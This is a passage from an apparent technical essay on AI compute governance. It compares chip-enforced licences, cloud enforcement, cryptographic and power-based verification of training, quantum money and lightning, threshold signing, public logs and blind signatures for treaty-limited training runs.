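An unlicensed chip could slow down instead of switching off. Ansari describes a RAND design in which a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the 58-day run would take almost 16 years, but the owner could still test and maintain the machines. Alternatively, a chip could restrict only its fast links to other chips, which would leave it useful for small jobs. This is becoming less reliable as developers learn to train models with less communication between chips. The chips that trained INTELLECT-1 were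 spread across several continents and synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Cloud companies can enforce licences without any new chips. They already record each customer's chip-hours for billing, and they can suspend an account. Ansari rates both abilities as currently deployable. Cloud companies would also be the most natural verifiers for Wiesner's tokens, because each site would need one set of photon detectors instead of one per chip, and the issuer could give every company a copy of the secret table.

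A developer can split a training run between cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, could be hidden as 58 jobs of $10^{22}$ FLOP each. If every job needed tokens, splitting the run wouldn't reduce the number of tokens required, and the companies wouldn't have to share customer records. But vouchers would achieve the same result, since a cloud company can easily check with the issuer before it starts a job.

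Neither kind of credential would apply to a customer who moved to a cloud company in a country without the rule. A developer that owns its data centre is its own operator, so the issuer would have to rely on the chips or on inspectors. Inspections need no new technology, according to Ansari, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors also have to find the chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that factories are producing growing numbers of chips without any of these mechanisms. At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each, about 3,200 such chips could complete the $10^{26}$ FLOP run in a year without a licence.

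### Checking the work instead of the permission

A government might not need licences at all if it could find out afterwards what a data centre had computed. In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, described how two countries that distrust each other might do this without revealing their secrets. Their scheme relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. It doesn't reveal the data, but it later proves whether someone has produced the same data or a substitute. The scheme works roughly as follows:

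1. While the data centre runs, trusted hardware makes commitments to the code, the data and the model's parameters.
2. The other country receives the commitments, but not the material behind them.
3. The developer sends the material in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both countries have helped to build and secure.
4. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules.
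5. Only the result of the test leaves the building.

The neutral data centre doesn't have to repeat the whole run. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed saving snapshots of a model during training, so that a checker could repeat short segments between them. If a fraction $p$ of the segments broke the rules, and the checker repeated $m$ segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one would be

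$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $m = 300$, this is 95%. With segments of one chip-hour, the checker would repeat about 0.001% of the run. The 95% figure assumes that repeating a bad segment always exposes it. In practice, chips may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so the checker has to allow small discrepancies and still detect cheating.

Harack and colleagues consider two kinds of hardware for making the commitments. One is confidential computing, which some AI chips already offer. It protects a program and its data even from the machine's owner, and can prove to an outsider which program ran. This approach could be quick to introduce on those chips, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that confidential computing didn't yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

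The alternative is to put new devices in the network and make commitments to all the traffic passing through them. Inspectors would check that the data centre had no other network connections. These devices could use older manufacturing methods, so both countries could examine them or produce them jointly. By contrast, nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced AI chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of concentrated work, though they say the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are unknown. Overall, they judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

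*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network approach. It proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world as raw evidence for later checks. It explicitly leaves out the problem of undeclared chips, which might be in a building without a recorder.

Measuring a datacentre's electricity use can provide evidence of training that doesn't depend on the developer's computers. Power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm during training, as thousands of chips repeat the same step together. In the model that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses, this rhythm appears as a sharp line in the frequency spectrum, at 0.9 cycles per second in one example. Answering customers' requests produces no such line. The line can disappear if the power delivery equipment happens to suppress that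 frequency. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes measurements much closer to the chip. Its recordings from an Nvidia H200 include episodes of training hidden in work that the operator had declared as serving customers.

Earlier software that classifies jobs from power use, network traffic and similar data identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody had systematically tested it on developers trying to fool it. Even without deception, if 10 of every 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs. With that many false alarms, a flag would be good enough for deciding where to send an inspector, but not for accusing anyone.

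Credentials play a smaller part in this kind of system. The hardware needs keys to sign its commitments, so that a developer can't forge them. Licences could also state what the issuer approved, so that the checker can compare it with the work. But preventing copies matters much less if the data centre records all its computation. If two chips logged work under licence number 52 on the same day, the records would show the double use, even if the licence were an ordinary file.

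The drawback is that checking happens after the computation. If the neutral data centre took a week to detect a violation, the developer could have used 140,000 chip-days by then, or 12% of the run. A licence that the chip enforces can prevent the computation from starting. Governments might therefore want both checking and chip-enforced licences, but a quantum token would not improve the recording or the checking.

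### Programs that run only once

Someone who favours quantum tokens could object that all of this treats the token as a permit. If the token were itself the ability to compute, computing would use it up, and nobody would need a meter or an off-switch.

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed something close to this, called one-time programs, which a user can run on one input of their choice and never again. Ordinary software can't work this way, because the user can copy it before running it. Their proposal needed a memory device that held two strings, gave out whichever one the user chose and then destroyed itself.

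Quantum states can replace that device for some programs but not for others. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*, explain why it is impossible for any deterministic program, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same input. Anne Broadbent, Gus Gutoski and Douglas Stebila had shown in 2013 how a user could cheat:

1. Run the program on one input, but keep all the intermediate results in quantum form.
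2. Measure only the answer. Since only one answer is possible, the measurement disturbs nothing.
3. Run the whole computation backwards, which restores the token.
4. Start again with a different input.

A bank can check one of Wiesner's quantum banknotes without damaging it because a measurement doesn't disturb a quantum state when its result is certain. The arithmetic in AI training is also deterministic, since multiplying the same two tables of numbers should always give the same product. A quantum token used for this arithmetic could therefore be reused, so it can't limit how many times someone multiplies. People also already know how to multiply without a token.

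Programs that make random choices are more promising. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2024) starts from the problem that a company selling access to an AI model must either run the model on its own servers, which requires constant communication, or give customers a copy they can use without limit. In the paper's scheme, the customer receives a disguised copy of the program and, for each use, a quantum signing token of the kind Ben-David and Sattath devised.

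To use the program on an input $x$, the customer signs $x$ with the token, which produces a signature $z$. The program checks the signature, calculates its random choices by hashing $x$ and $z$, and gives its answer. Because the choices depend on the signature, measuring the answer has almost the same effect as measuring the signature. After that, the customer can no longer reverse the computation and sign something else.

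The token's size does not depend on the program's size. The customer needs only enough quantum equipment to store and measure the token, and the program can run on ordinary chips.

The protection depends on how unpredictable the program's answer is. If the most likely answer has probability at most $2^{-\tau}$ and an attacker runs the program $q$ times, the attacker's advantage in the central step of the proof is at most about $q^3 \times 2^{-\tau}$. With $q = 2^{40}$ and $\tau = 256$, that is $2^{-136}$. A program that answers only yes or no has $\tau \le 1$, so the bound guarantees no protection. The proof also requires the answer to *every* input to be unpredictable, and an AI model might not meet this requirement for a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

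Even unpredictable answers don't always make a program safe. Gupte and colleagues constructed a family of programs whose answers look highly random to anyone who runs them once, but whose one-time versions reveal the entire program. They proved that their own scheme gives every program a weaker kind of protection, but one that protects some programs very little. Both schemes rely on hiding the program inside a black box. Practical obfuscation would have to replace the black box, and it has the same problems here as for one-shot signatures.

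### A budget that the user cannot reset

*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications*, from September 2026, extends the idea from one use to many. A query-limited program can stop after $k$ runs, or after its runs have used up a budget. It can keep count in its memory, which the user can't restore to an earlier state.

The scheme uses one-shot signatures, whose keys can each sign only once, to stop the user from going back and running an earlier step differently. Before each run, the user makes a new one-shot key and gives its serial number to the program. The user then signs the input with the current key, which uses that key up. The program returns its answer and its updated memory, and signs the memory together with the new key's serial number. The next run will work only with that memory and that key. To rerun an earlier step with a different input, the user would need either a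 second signature from a used key or a forged signature from the program.

The size of the quantum token hardly depends on the number of runs, so a token for 1.16 million runs would be little larger than a token for one. In another version, the user can run the program as often as they like and later prove how much they owe. Once the program has produced the proof, it can't be run again. This provides a meter that the user can't turn back, without tamper-resistant hardware.

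But it meters only the hidden program. Developers already have their own training code, or can download some, and can run it on any chip that doesn't demand a licence, so they would have no reason to use the government's hidden version. Hiding the code would also slow it down. Even a thousandfold slowdown, which is far less than general-purpose obfuscation causes, would stretch the 58-day run to 159 years.

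The manufacturer could try to make the program indispensable by leaving something out of each chip, such as a set of internal settings, and having the token supply it every morning. The chip would have to hold those settings while it worked and erase them at the end of the day. A developer who could read the settings or prevent their erasure would never need another token, so the system would again depend on protecting the chip from its owner.

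Query-limited programs would also suit signing the licences themselves, although nobody seems to have proposed this. The issuer could give the developer a hidden program with a budget of 1.16 million signatures. Each morning, it would sign ordinary chip-bound licences for the chips the developer named, and it could reject any chip that wasn't on an approved list. This would serve the same purpose as the tamper-resistant signing box, but without a box for the developer to open. It would also be simpler for the chips than one-shot licences, since they would only have to check one ordinary signature.

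Signing suits this approach because it is a small calculation that depends on a secret and can include random choices. The main danger is that someone might extract the signing key from the hidden program, so the issuer would want a separate key for each developer. The chips would still have to count each day's work and stop when that work is done.

Such a program must keep its quantum state intact between uses, but quantum memories are short-lived. *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement* (Stambler, 2025) describes a program that can produce a fresh copy of itself with a new quantum state each time it runs, while the old copy becomes useless. A memory that lasts a few seconds would then be enough, provided the developer renews the program before each state decays.

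Errors would build up over many renewals, so Stambler uses several copies of each small token and accepts the majority result. Suppose the developer renewed the program every second for a week, each renewal signed 1,000 bits, and each small token worked 90% of the time. By a standard statistical bound, 78 copies of each token would keep the total chance of failure below 1%. However, the developer would need a quantum computer able to make 78,000 new tokens every second, and a power cut of more than a few seconds would destroy the licence.

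Stambler's scheme also needs a component that accepts only non-quantum inputs. Stambler suggests that trusted hardware or a trusted third party could provide it. If the developer kept this hardware on site, it would have to protect a secret, as the signing box does, but it wouldn't have to keep count of the licences it had issued. The developer would therefore gain nothing by restoring the hardware's memory to an earlier state, but could still break the system by reading the secret.

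## Whether the issuer can be trusted

Between rival states, the issuer may be as likely to cheat as the developer. Suppose states A and B agree to limit themselves to one training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP each, or 1.16 million chip-days, and an office in state A issues all the licences. The office could grant extra licences to A's laboratories or reject valid licences presented by B's. It could also use its records to track what B's laboratories are doing, and a thief could steal its secret key.

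### Extra licences

An issuer who knows the states of ordinary quantum tokens can make more of them. *Breaking and making quantum money* (Lutomirski, Aaronson and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that every scheme in which the bank builds its notes from a classical secret has this weakness. The paper proposed "collision-free" money, in which even the bank can't make two notes with the same serial number. *Quantum Lightning Never Strikes the Same State Twice* (Zhandry, 2017) formally defined the idea and named it quantum lightning, because every bolt is supposed to be different.

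One way to make a bolt is similar to making a one-shot signing key. The maker computes the hash of every input in superposition and measures the hash value $y$, which becomes the serial number. This leaves the qubits in a superposition of all the inputs that hash to $y$. Measuring two such states with the same $y$ would almost certainly reveal a collision, so if collisions are too hard to find, nobody can make a second bolt with the same serial number.

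The verifier must also be able to tell the superposition from a single input. Otherwise a cheater could pick one input $x$, compute its hash, and hand in $|x\rangle$ twice. Most hash functions don't allow this check, which is why quantum lightning is hard to build. One-shot signing keys do allow it, so they are also quantum lightning, with the public key as the serial number. Shmueli and Zhandry's proof for their one-shot scheme therefore covers quantum lightning too. *On the Cryptographic Futility of Non-Collapsing Measurements* (2025) helps explain why that proof needs a lattice assumption as well as obfuscation. It shows that no construction of the usual "black-box" kind can produce quantum lightning from obfuscation and one-way permutations alone.

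Quantum lightning allows only one token per serial number, but it doesn't limit how many serial numbers there are. In Zhandry's version of quantum money, the bank signs the serial number of each bolt, so a dishonest issuer could make and sign another million bolts. Lutomirski and colleagues therefore suggested that the bank publish a list of every note it intends to make. Hull and colleagues note that anyone could then verify an upper limit on the money in circulation. For licences, A and B would have to agree on a list of 1.16 million serial numbers for each state, and every chip would reject a token that wasn't on it. With the 264-bit public keys of the smaller one-shot scheme, each list would be 38 megabytes.

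The two states would also have to agree on who sets up the scheme. Muraleedharan and colleagues say a trusted third party should run the setup for one-shot signatures. If A's office ran it and kept the secret cipher key, it could duplicate any token on the list. The states could try to run the setup jointly so that neither learned the key, but this would add more cryptography to a scheme that is already impractical.

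Zhandry also describes a currency with no issuer, in which a bolt counts as a coin only if the hash of its serial number starts with enough zeros. Requiring 40 zeros would mean making about a trillion bolts for each coin. Rival states could use this scheme to avoid trusting an issuer, but the number of licences each state obtained would depend on how much quantum computing it could afford, so the treaty could no longer set the limit.

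### Requiring several signatures

The simplest classical remedy is to have both states sign every licence. B would stop signing once A had received 1.16 million licences, and A's chips would reject any licence without B's signature. With ML-DSA, the two signatures would total less than five kilobytes per licence.

However, B could also stop A's legitimate run by refusing to sign. Harack and colleagues point out that when every key holder must agree, each has a veto. Every place that holds a key also becomes a target, because destroying one key would prevent any future licences from being issued. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from only a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds.

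If a licence needs $t$ signatures from $n$ signers, then $t$ signers must conspire to grant extra licences, while $n - t + 1$ can block valid ones. These two numbers add up to $n + 1$, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier unless more signers join. The table assumes that each year, each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others.

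| Who must sign | Signers needed to grant extra licences | Signers needed to block licences | Chance that thieves can forge licences | Chance that lost keys stop all licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's office alone | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 0.01% | 2% |
| any two of A, B and a neutral body | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adding a neutral body gives the best balance, although each state would worry that the other might win it over.

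The signers could also split a single signing key between them by a method called secret sharing. For example, the key can be the number at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, with each party receiving one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but one point alone reveals nothing, however much computing power its holder has. A chip then has to check only one signature, and the parties can issue new shares without changing the public key built into the chip. However, they would need a way to sign without reassembling the key, since anyone who held the whole key could sign alone. Methods for doing this are less mature for post-quantum signatures than for older ones.

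### Publishing every licence

A public log would make extra licences visible without giving B a veto over each one. The web already uses public logs for the certificates that vouch for a website's identity. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued these certificates, created hundreds of false ones, including one for Google. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates without evidence of an entry in public logs.

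A log for licences could work as follows:

1. A's office adds each licence to a list that it can extend but not edit.
2. It combines the hashes of all the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry would change the root.
3. A chip accepts a licence only if it comes with the hashes that connect it to the root. For 1.16 million licences, that takes 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.
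4. B downloads the list, counts the entries and checks that they produce the same root.

An extra licence would then either appear in B's count or fail on the chip. The office could still try to show one list to B and another to the chips. To prevent this, the chips could require B's signature on each day's root. B would sign once a day instead of 20,000 times, but it would regain its veto. If B only monitored the log, it could detect extra licences but couldn't prevent their use.

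Harack and colleagues make a similar point about a licensing system that a state runs for its own chips. The state's rival must be sure that it sees every licence issued and that no chip can run secretly without one. A log helps only with the first requirement.

Quantum lightning needs a list of serial numbers, which is itself a public log. With chip-bound licences, the log is enough, because a second copy of a listed licence is useless. Quantum lightning would help only with bearer licences that verifiers check without contacting each other. In that case, A's office could give the same listed voucher to two isolated data centres and both would accept it, but it couldn't make two bolts with the same serial number.

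### Refused licences and stolen keys

The no-cloning theorem doesn't stop an issuer from rejecting a genuine token. Gavinsky and colleagues' guarantee that genuine tokens will work doesn't cover a hostile bank, which could reject them all.

Signed licences protect the developer better than Wiesner tokens or vouchers do. Once A's office has signed a licence, B's chip can check it without asking anyone, and B can show the signature to a third country if there is a dispute. With a Wiesner token or a voucher, the office decides whether it is valid at the moment of use, and only the office has the table that could prove that decision wrong. The office could fix this for vouchers by publishing the hash of every voucher in advance.

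An issuer can still refuse to grant new licences. Harack and colleagues regard this as a political choice as well as a risk. A state that controls the licensing of its own chips can leave the agreement and keep using them. If its rival controls the licensing, the state could lose the use of its hardware by leaving, so its promise to stay is more credible. They compare this to mutual vulnerability in nuclear strategy. The number of licences granted in advance determines how long a state could keep computing after a refusal.

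If the issuer signs the serial numbers, a thief who steals the signing key can make new bolts and sign them, so quantum lightning is as exposed to key theft as ordinary licences are. Stealing the table for Wiesner tokens does less damage, because the thief can copy only the tokens listed in it and the issuer can cancel those. A stolen list of vouchers does equally limited damage, so the advantage comes from having a fixed list and not from quantum mechanics.

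### Tokens that all look the same

An issuer can trace any voucher it has made, because each voucher needs a different code and the issuer can record who received it. Gavinsky and colleagues avoid this by giving every user an identical quantum token. The bank draws a secret table $S$ with $M = 2^k$ random entries of $k$ bits each, and prepares every token in the state

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |i\rangle|S(i)\rangle.$$

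To use a token, the holder measures it in the 0/1 basis, which gives a random row number $i$ and the entry $S(i)$, and sends both to the bank. The bank accepts the pair if it matches the table and nobody has used it before. Different tokens almost certainly give different rows, but because the tokens are identical before measurement, the bank can't tell which token produced which row.

Measuring a token reveals only one row, so a holder can't redeem it twice. If users with $q$ tokens between them submit $N$ pairs, the chance that the bank accepts more than $q$ of them is at most $6N(q+1)/2^k$. For 1.16 million tokens and $2^{40}$ submitted pairs, keeping this chance below $2^{-128}$ takes $k = 191$, or 382 qubits per token.

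The proof is unconditional, but the table would contain more bits than the Sun has atoms. Gavinsky and colleagues say that they did not try to make the scheme efficient, and that the bank could calculate the entries from a short key. As with Wiesner's notes, protection against forgery would then depend on a computational assumption, but the users' anonymity would not, because it requires only that the tokens be identical.

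### Checking for hidden marks

A dishonest bank might secretly mark some tokens. Users can look for marks with the swap test, which compares two unknown quantum states:

1. Prepare an extra qubit in the state $|+\rangle$.
2. Swap the two tokens if the extra qubit is $|1\rangle$, and leave them alone if it is $|0\rangle$.
3. Measure the extra qubit in the diagonal basis.

If the tokens are identical, swapping them changes nothing, so the extra qubit stays in $|+\rangle$ and both tokens survive undamaged. A result of $|-\rangle$ proves that they differ. For tokens in states $|\phi\rangle$ and $|\psi\rangle$, this happens with probability

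$$P(\text{difference detected}) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,|\langle\phi|\psi\rangle|^2,$$

where $|\langle\phi|\psi\rangle|^2$ is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty.

Gavinsky and colleagues describe a mark that doesn't change the results a user sees. The bank entangles the token with a quantum record of the row number, which it keeps. When the user redeems the token, the bank measures its record and finds the same row. Compared with an honest token, a token marked in this way has an average overlap of only $1/M$, so one swap test detects the mark with a probability of almost exactly 1/2. If a developer compared ten marked tokens with ten honest ones, it would detect the tracking with probability

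$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^{10} \approx 99.9\%.$$

A fainter mark is harder to detect but gives the bank less information. If a swap test would detect a difference between two tokens with probability $p$, the bank can tell which of the two someone has redeemed with probability at most $\tfrac12 + \sqrt{p}$. For $p = 1\%$, that is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Users have to compare their tokens with other people's, because the bank could link two tokens sold to the same user so that row $i$ from one always comes with row $h(i)$ from the other, for some secret rule $h$. If $h$ matches the rows in pairs, so that $h(h(i)) = i$, a swap test between the two linked tokens always passes. Comparing either one with an honest token from someone else would detect the link about half the time. Gavinsky and colleagues suggest that users occasionally exchange tokens at random. In the treaty example,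 the exchange would have to cross the border, because A's office could give all of B's laboratories the same mark.

The test requires a quantum memory and a small quantum processor, but not every user has to run it. Gavinsky and colleagues compare it to a financial audit, which keeps most companies honest even though auditors visit only some of them.

Even if a token carries no mark, the issuer can see which network address a redemption comes from, and can easily recognise a site that redeems 20,000 tokens every morning.

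### Blind signatures

In the early 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum found a classical way to keep payments anonymous, called a blind signature. The user chooses the serial number, and the bank signs it without seeing it. Gavinsky and colleagues' argument that classical tokens are traceable applies only to codes that the bank chooses.

In Chaum's version, the bank publishes two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. These are ordinary RSA keys, so raising a number to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$, modulo $N$, gives back the original number. Let $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, and suppose the user wants a signature on the number 5.

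1. The user picks a random number, say 2, and sends the bank $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which is 7 modulo 33.
2. The bank signs it by calculating $7^7$, which is 28 modulo 33, and returns the result.
3. The user divides by 2 and gets 14, which is the bank's signature on 5.

Anyone can check the signature, because $14^3 = 2744$, which is 5 modulo 33. The bank has seen only the 7, which different random choices could have produced from many other numbers. As *two faces of blindness* explains, a blind signature must hide the message during signing and prevent the signer from later working out when it made a particular signature. Chaum's method does both, and *RSA Blind Signatures*, by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, gives a detailed specification that software developers can use today.

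A large quantum computer could factor $N$ and forge these signatures. But it couldn't identify past users, because the random number completely hides the message if the bank generated its public key properly. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) reviews lattice-based replacements meant to resist quantum computers, and a digital cash scheme that uses these replacements.

| Scheme | Anonymity rests on | Protection against forgery rests on | What the user needs |
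|---|---|---|---|
| Identical quantum tokens | quantum mechanics, if enough users run swap tests | quantum mechanics with an impossibly large table, or one-way functions with a short key | a quantum link, and a memory and processor for swap tests |
| RSA blind signatures | no computational assumption, if the public key is sound | a problem related to factoring, which a quantum computer could solve | an ordinary computer |
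| Lattice-based blind signatures | usually lattice problems | lattice problems | an ordinary computer |

Both the quantum tokens and Chaum's signed serial numbers need a redemption list. A bank that uses blind signatures could also mark its users by signing with a different key for each. Users can detect this by comparing the bank's public keys, which is much easier than running a swap test.

### Would a regulator want anonymous licences?

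A national regulator probably wouldn't license chips it couldn't identify. Petrie suggests that it could ask licence applicants who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If inspectors found that some chips were missing, the regulator could stop licensing them. It couldn't do either without knowing which chips each licence was for.

States that distrust each other have a better reason to want some anonymity. Harack and colleagues warn that revealing where military hardware is could make it vulnerable, and sketch sealed data centres in shipping containers that could prove compliance without revealing their location. B might let A's office count its chip-days but object to it learning which chips are active and when.

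Blind signatures could give B this protection with chip-bound licences. A's office would create a new numbered key for each day and publish its public half. A signature under key number 12, for example, would allow a chip to run for one day. B would disguise the identity numbers of 20,000 chips and have the office sign them. The office would know that it had granted exactly 20,000 chip-days, but not which chips had received them. Each chip would store the number 12 and reject that key from then on, as in Petrie's first design, so nobody would need a redemption list or quantum equipment. But A's office could no longer refuse a licence to a chip that B had smuggled.
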